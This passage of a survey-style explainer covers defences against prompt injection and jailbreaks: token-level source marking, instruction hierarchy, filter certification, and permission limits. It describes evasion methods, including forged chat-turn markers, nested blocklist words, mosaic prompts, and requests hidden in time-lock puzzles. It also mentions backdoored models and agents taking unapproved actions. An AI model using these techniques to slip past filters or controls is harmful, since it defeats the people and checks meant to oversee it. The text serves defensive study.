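| Correct answers without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Attack success: no marker | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success: forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack, including the misspelled markers that get past nameless tokenization, but it got about 34 more of the 296 ordinary questions wrong. Zverev and colleagues had found little loss of quality on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. About three quarters of its 805 prompts contain no separate data, so the rotation hardly affects them. Every task in Yang and colleagues' test required the model to read a text marked as data. A model that uses such text less would resist injections and make more mistakes,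 but the comparison doesn't establish that this explains ASIDE's results.

Source vectors greatly reduced the success of forged markers, but plain injections worked twice as often as on the ordinary model. Adding nameless tokenization cut the success of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%. It made almost no difference for ASIDE.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

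Yang and colleagues used fixed attacks, as did Zverev and colleagues. An attacker who knows the defence can instead search for text that gets past it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, show how much this matters. They trained three models to prefer responses that ignored injected instructions. Fixed attacks then succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, whether the models used reserved tokens or source vectors. An automated search with full access to the weights did much better:

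| Model | Reserved tokens | Source vector at the input | Source vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The last column is Kariyappa and Suh's own method, which adds a separately trained source vector before each layer and after the last one. This design fits the probe results, in which an added vector became harder to detect in later layers. It adds only about 400,000 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. The input vector alone did better than reserved tokens in two models and worse in the third. The search optimized text to make the model produce one fixed phrase in single-turn tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents that call tools.

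Two automated searches also succeeded less than 2% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' model. For one search, much of this resistance came from fine-tuning. That search succeeded 50.7% of the time on the original model, 3.2% after the same fine-tuning without the source components, and 1.4% with them. The other search still succeeded 19.7% of the time after fine-tuning alone, so the source components made a larger difference there.

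Source marks offer little protection when the attacker is the user. Wu and colleagues used adaptive attacks to request harmful content in 50 cases. Their models answered safely in at most 4% of them, with or without source vectors. The software had correctly marked the requests as coming from the user, whom the models are supposed to obey. The training data also hadn't taught the models to refuse such attacks.

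### Ranking sources with ordinary tags

The more established approach keeps the usual tags and trains the model to obey them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares current models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that models defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Developers can teach this with examples in which a less privileged message contains an attempt to override a more privileged one, and the correct response still follows the more privileged one.

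Wu and colleagues built their own version of this training, because the original data wasn't available, and combined it with source vectors in Llama-3-8B. They tested a simple injection and an automatic attack in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised the injected text.

| Training and marks | Simple injection succeeded | Automatic attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tags only | 35.6% | 60.1% |
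| Ordinary training, source vectors added | 17.8% | 42.8% |
| Hierarchy training, tags only | 16.4% | 34.6% |
| Hierarchy training, source vectors added | 13.0% | 30.3% |

Hierarchy training with ordinary tags reduced the success of both attacks more than source vectors did without hierarchy training. Combining hierarchy training with source vectors worked best, but the automatic attack still succeeded almost a third of the time.

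Large AI companies also rank sources in their published policies. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks instructions by source and by default gives tool outputs no authority to instruct the model. Anthropic's Claude has a similar but less strict ranking. These policies set which source should prevail, but developers still have to choose how the model recognises each one. Switching a model with role labels, such as gpt-oss, to source vectors would require further training, and every program that runs it would have to supply each token's source along with its identifier.

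## What input filtering can and cannot guarantee

A filter's owner could make four promises about the messages that reach a model. Each promise in the table is stronger and harder to prove than the one above it.

| Guarantee | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No message produces a reserved identifier | the way the encoder works | one message that produces one |
| The text is in a standard form and contains nothing on a list | a clean-up that runs until nothing changes | one listed item in the text the model receives |
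| The filter's decision survives a limited number of edits | a calculation that covers every permitted edit | one permitted edit that changes the decision |
| No message carries a forbidden meaning | a test of meaning that is right about every possible text | one forbidden request that gets through |

Most owners want the last guarantee. A single counterexample refutes any of the four, but passing a test proves little. Yang and colleagues found no failures among the 16,415 strings they tried on their nameless tokenizer. Even if those strings had been a random sample of all possible strings, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, and an attacker needs only one failure.

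### Keeping reserved identifiers out of messages

Nameless tokenization provides this guarantee by design. A service can also encode each incoming message, compare every token identifier with the template's reserved ones, and reject the message if any match. This check would work even for a model like Kimi-K2, whose base vocabulary contains some of its markers.

Chen and colleagues compare this kind of separation to the history of the telephone. Early payphones sent a 2,600-hertz tone over the voice channel to signal that a caller had hung up. People made free calls by producing the same tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. The phone system eventually moved its signals to a separate channel, where callers could not imitate them with sound. Prepared statements solved SQL injection in a similar way, by passing the command and the user's data to the database as separate inputs.

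David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison with databases is dangerous. He points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only ever predicts the next token. Separating the identifiers protects the boundary between messages, but the model may therefore still follow an instruction inside the data.

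The guarantee can still matter a great deal against a particular attack. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 24 retrieved documents, each containing an attempt to open a system turn. All 24 attempts worked under standard tokenization, and one worked under nameless tokenization.

### Normalising before deleting

A filter has to do its steps in the right order to guarantee that a text contains nothing on a list. Suppose it deletes "recipe" and then applies NFKC, which turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. If a visitor types the word with a full-width "r", the deletion step finds no match, and NFKC then produces "recipe". Invisible characters cause the same problem if the filter removes them after checking the list.

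A filter that normalises text and then makes only one deletion pass can still leave a forbidden word behind. Deleting "recipe" from "recirecipepe", for example, leaves "recipe". StruQ's filter repeated its deletions for this reason. Deletion can also undo the normalisation. If "e" is followed by "x" and a combining accent, deleting the "x" puts the accent next to the "e", which looks like "é" but isn't in the standard form.

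The filter therefore has to repeat both steps until the text stops changing. If $N$ is normalisation, $D$ is one deletion pass and $x_0$ is the original message, the rule is:

$$x_{k+1}=D(N(x_k))\quad\text{until}\quad x_{k+1}=x_k$$

Repeatedly normalising the text and deleting listed items always ends, because each deletion shortens the text and normalisation leaves its length unchanged, if we count the separate parts of accented letters and compatibility variants. When the text stops changing, the last pass deleted nothing, so the text contains no listed item and is already in the standard form.

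An attacker can make the loop slow by nesting the listed word many times. A 6,000-character message could contain 1,000 nested copies of "recipe" and need 1,000 deletion passes, which together would scan about three million characters. A service can avoid this by rejecting the message after one normalised check, or by replacing each match with a symbol that appears in no listed item, so the pieces on either side can't join.

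A filter can guarantee only that forbidden words are absent from the text that leaves it. In web addresses, "%65" stands for the letter "e", so a filter that removes "recipe" could let "recip%65" through, and a later program that decodes addresses would turn it into "recipe". A service should therefore filter after the last step that changes the text, or filter again at that point.

Even a correct loop guarantees only that certain strings are absent. A visitor can still ask for "cooking instructions".

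### Certifying every substitution at once

A filter's owner could try to cover such rewording by allowing each word to change into any of several similar words. If a message has 20 words and each has five substitutes, there are six choices at every position:

$$6^{20}\approx 3.7\times 10^{15}$$

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied film reviews that had a median of $10^{31}$ variants each, made by substituting words. Checking that many texts at a million a second would take far more than a century, so they instead calculated limits on how much any variant could affect a classifier.

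The method, interval bound propagation, finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the permitted words' vectors. Suppose the permitted words are "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.2, 0.1) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.3). The first coordinate then lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. If the classifier adds the coordinates and calls a total above 0.5 positive, the lowest possible total is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so all three words are certain to count as positive. In a real network, the method computes these limits layer by layer up to the output.

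The limits can be too wide because they include combinations that belong to no word. The lowest total for a real word is 0.9, for "fine". If the classifier's threshold were 0.8, all three words would pass, but the calculation couldn't prove that they would.

Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep these limits narrow. When an attacker could choose the substitutions, a normally trained classifier correctly classified 8% of film reviews, compared with 35% for one trained on extra examples with substitutions and 75% for theirs. But the classifiers were small by today's standards. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use for BERT, a language model from 2018. The limits that Newhouse and colleagues calculated for transformers grew uncontrollably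 for the same reason.

The certificate also depends on which words count as similar. Jia and colleagues took each word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues built to keep antonyms apart. They dropped neighbours beyond a set distance and substitutions that made the sentence too improbable. The certificate doesn't cover synonyms outside that neighbourhood or sentences with a different structure.

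### Erase and check

An attacker may instead keep the forbidden request and add text that confuses the filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check. It deletes parts of a message in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and flags the message if any version is flagged.

The proof is short. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a request, and the method tries every deletion of up to $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. The method therefore catches the altered message whenever the filter would have caught the original:

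$$P(\text{altered message flagged})\ \ge\ P(\text{original request flagged})$$

The basic filter was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. It needed protection because an automated search could make it miss every harmful prompt by adding 12 tokens.

The cost depends on where the added tokens can be. If they're all at the end, a limit of 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If they form one block anywhere in a 100-token message, it requires 1,811. If they can be scattered, even a limit of two tokens requires more:

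$$1+100+\binom{100}{2}=1+100+4{,}950=5{,}051$$

Kumar and colleagues measured the time for scattered tokens on 120 safe prompts, using one A100 processor.

| Maximum tokens erased | Safe prompts labelled safe | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

Their prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens, because a 100-token prompt would need about 1.3 billion checks at a limit of six.

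If an attacker inserts text in the middle of a word, deleting that text may leave the word split into unusual tokens. Erase-and-check avoids this by turning each shortened version of the prompt back into text before the filter reads it.

### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only harmful prompts that the filter recognises without an attack. A second version of erase-and-check used Llama 2 as its filter, which recognised 92% of 520 such prompts, so the guarantee is 92% and the other 8% might get through unchanged. DistilBERT recognised all 120 of its test prompts, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5% on similar prompts.

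Running many checks can also cause more false alarms, which the certificate doesn't limit. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000. If its errors were independent, 5,051 checks would produce at least one false alarm for about 40% of harmless messages. The actual rate should be lower, because errors on nearly identical texts tend to occur together. Kumar and colleagues found that the Llama 2 version became less accurate on safe prompts as the number of checks rose. They largely avoided this with DistilBERT by including shortened safe prompts in its training data.

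Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and uses the outcome that most copies produce. If $a$ is the chance that one altered copy stops the attack, the chance that most of an odd number $N$ of copies do so is:

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

Voting helps only against attacks that small changes usually break. With five copies, the majority stops the attack 94% of the time when $a=0.8$, but only 16% of the time when $a=0.3$, which is worse than a single copy.

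SmoothLLM's original proof assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually instead of dropping to zero, and replaces the assumption with a chance of failure estimated from data. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes some tokens at random while keeping the chat template intact. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the worst result that a limited number of edits could produce, but its certificate for attacks only shows that the model won't begin with a particular agreeable word, so it doesn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening.

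None of these methods helps much when the whole message carries the forbidden request. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on six open models, using 100 fluent prompts from public sources that had not been adapted to the defences. Erasing more tokens did not change the attacks' success rate, because the prompts had no added block to remove. Random character changes made some attacks more successful. A filter that looks for improbable text flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials, and a monitor that followed whole conversations missed 87.9% of successful attacks.

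Someone could instead try to certify that a classifier recognises harmful meaning, but nobody has a precise definition of "harmful" for text. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew a region around the internal states that known harmful prompts produced in a classifier, then searched the region for points that the classifier would label safe. With box-shaped regions, they found such points in all three classifiers they tested, although the classifiers scored well on ordinary tests. But a point in the box may not match any text someone could type, as with the impossible combinations of coordinates in the word example, so the result disproves a guarantee for the whole region without necessarily revealing a usable attack.

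### Programs, codes and harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter could reliably recognise forbidden meaning. They distinguish syntactic filters, which check whether a text matches a pattern, from semantic filters, which assess what it means, and give three arguments against relying on semantic filters.

One limit on input filtering concerns messages that contain programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can decide whether a program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a recipe, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. We could hide that program's output and add an instruction to print a recipe after it finishes. The combined program would print a recipe exactly when the original program finishes.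 But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every program it can't prove harmless. Such a filter could guarantee that it accepts only harmless programs, but it would also reject many useful ones.

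Their second argument concerns a model's outputs. Suppose a model can answer only "red", "blue", "green" or "grey", and its owner forbids "red". A user could ask it to swap "red" and "blue", so that "blue" means "red". If the filter doesn't know which code the user chose, any of the four words could stand for the forbidden one. The proof assumes that a text counts as forbidden whenever the user might be able to decode it into something forbidden. Under that rule, the filter has to allow every output or none.

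This standard is very strict, since it treats an ordinary "blue" as suspicious even if nobody asked for a code. The argument also assumes that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't rule out input filters, or filters that read the request and the answer together. A filter that sees the user ask for a swap has much more evidence that the answer is in code.

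A user could recover a forbidden text through a model that can answer only yes or no by asking about one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions. This defeats the guarantee in principle, but a service could easily notice or limit so many similar questions.

The strongest practical argument against relying on input filters is that people can divide a forbidden task into harmless parts. If a website refuses to give a recipe for apple pie, a visitor could ask about pastry, fruit fillings and oven temperatures in separate conversations. Each question is acceptable, and the filter checks it without access to the other two. Glukhov and colleagues call such questions mosaic prompts. The user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so the method helps least when that is the hard part.

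### A request that takes too long to read

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result about input filters that run much faster than the model and can't see inside it. These conditions fit many services, because a filter as large as the model would be expensive and would itself need to be trustworthy. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, so it can't just reject everything.

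The proof hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to calculate

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,\qquad n=p\,q$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers and "mod" means the remainder after division. For a toy example, let $p=5$, $q=7$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. Someone who knows only that $n$ is 35 squares the number 2 ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 35 each time, and gets 16.

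The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent, $2^{10}=1{,}024$, with its remainder after division by $(5-1)(7-1)=24$, which is 16. Calculating $2^{16}$ takes only four squarings and gives the same remainder. With primes hundreds of digits long and $t$ set to a billion, the shortcut would take a few thousand steps and the long way a billion. Researchers believe that splitting the work among many processors can't speed up the long way.

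The attacker encrypts a request using the puzzle's answer as the key, so it looks like random bits. A program that writes innocent text then uses these bits in place of its usual random choices. If "big" and "large" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 could select "big" and a 1 "large". A fast filter can't distinguish the result from ordinary innocent text. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the text, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

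Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no fast filter can protect. They don't prove this for every model, and they acknowledge that the one they construct may seem contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search innocent messages for puzzles and solve them. But the researchers argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016.

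Other proven versions of the result defeat much more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker by using a secret key. A model could do this if its developer or its training had given it a hidden way to receive instructions. A service that runs an untrusted model therefore has reason not to depend on an input filter alone.

The main proof doesn't rule out output filters, which could still catch an obviously forbidden answer to the decrypted request. Ball and colleagues have a separate result for outputs, but it assumes that the harm is hidden in a puzzle and therefore hard to recognise. A filter could also reword each message before the model reads it, which would disturb the hidden choices. However, Ball and colleagues show that some attacks would survive limited rewording if a sufficiently durable form of watermarking exists.

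In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, for filters that rewrite messages. In a simple example, messages lie on a line, their risk scores rise from 0 to 2, and scores below 1 count as safe. The filter must leave safe messages unchanged, and its output must change gradually as the message changes. Since it leaves messages that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged, it must also leave the message that scores exactly 1 unchanged. That message doesn't count as safe, so the filter hasn't made every message safe.

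A borderline message may do little harm, and proving that clearly unsafe messages remain requires further assumptions about how steeply the risk rises. The theorem also doesn't apply to most of the filters in use. Bhatt and colleagues state that it doesn't cover blocklists or classifiers that reject messages, which can treat two similar texts completely differently.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

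These results rule out certain guarantees, but a filter can be useful without one. Suppose a filter stops 99% of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the service treats blocked messages as evidence of an attack and suspends an account after three, the chance falls to about 3% per account. An attacker who can open many accounts or practise on a copy of the filter is much more likely to succeed.

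David C recommends logging because attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack in progress. He suggests that services consider keeping the model's full inputs and outputs and records of its tool calls. A filter that deletes suspicious text loses some of this evidence unless it also records the original message.

Filters work better against accidents than against attacks, because nobody is searching for the cases they miss. A user might paste a log file that contains chat markers, or copy invisible characters from a document. For accidents like these, the error rate on past messages is a reasonable guide to the error rate on future ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) provides a statistical guarantee of this kind for filters that use a language model as a judge. The guarantee assumes that new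 messages come from the same distribution as the test messages, so a change in users or attacks can invalidate it. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

Such guarantees require a lot of labelled data. If a filter catches all of 300 randomly chosen forbidden messages, its owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar messages. For the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1%, it would have to catch all of about 3,000.

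The owner also has to count the harm to ordinary users, whose requests may be wrongly refused and whose text about chat markers becomes unreadable when a filter strips the markers out. Deleting a few unused control characters does almost no harm, but blocking every message that mentions a common word may do more harm than the attacks it prevents would.

### What security agencies advise

Official advice now treats filters as one layer of protection. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He expects that developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection, and that they can only reduce its likelihood and impact. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt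 injection first among the risks for applications built on language models.

Large AI developers have worked to make models harder to deceive. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used its instruction-hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini, and David C cites work by Microsoft on marking which text is data. He considers these methods useful but points out that they add a distinction the underlying technology doesn't have. For stronger protection, he recommends designs that limit what the system can do, and he cites work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs.

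David C's argument starts from the confused deputy, security engineers' term for a program with special permissions that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so a designer should ask what would happen if an attacker could use the model's tools directly.

The advice has become more specific as companies have given models more freedom to act. In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advised organisations in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* to anticipate what could go wrong and consider whether a simpler solution would be less risky. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes similar British advice to start small, monitor agents' behaviour and plan for failures.

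The NCSC added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends running agents in a sandbox, closed off from other systems, and blocking network connections by default. It also says that each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only its current task, and that people should monitor riskier activity live and be able to stop the agent immediately.

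### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Permission limits can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on understanding the message. Suppose a banking assistant can pay only people the customer has already approved, up to £50 a day in total. Deceptive text can't make it exceed those limits. An ordinary program can enforce them by comparing the recipient's account number with a list and adding up the day's payments. Exact matching works here because the bank uses the account number to decide where the money goes, so a different number can't have the same effect.

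The limits can also depend on what the model has read. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's permissions. A stranger who sends an email can't read the recipient's files or send messages in their name, so an assistant shouldn't be able to either while it processes that email. The software has to track where the text came from, but it doesn't have to decide whether the text contains an instruction.

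This rule makes an assistant less useful because it would forbid the assistant from reading a stranger's invoice and paying it, even if the user wanted it to. The service could ask the user to approve the recipient and amount, but people who see such requests all day may approve them without reading them.

Designers also have to consider combinations of permissions. Reading a private file may be harmless, and so may opening a web page, but an agent that can do both may be able to send the file's contents to a stranger. Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about tools that combine individually permitted outputs into something forbidden. Checking each action separately would miss such combinations, so the agent may have to lose web access once it has read the file.

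Permission limits don't control what the model writes. A deceived assistant with no tools can still give its user a false summary of a web page, and a limit on payments won't stop a chatbot from answering a forbidden question. The software that enforces the limits can also have faults, and the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
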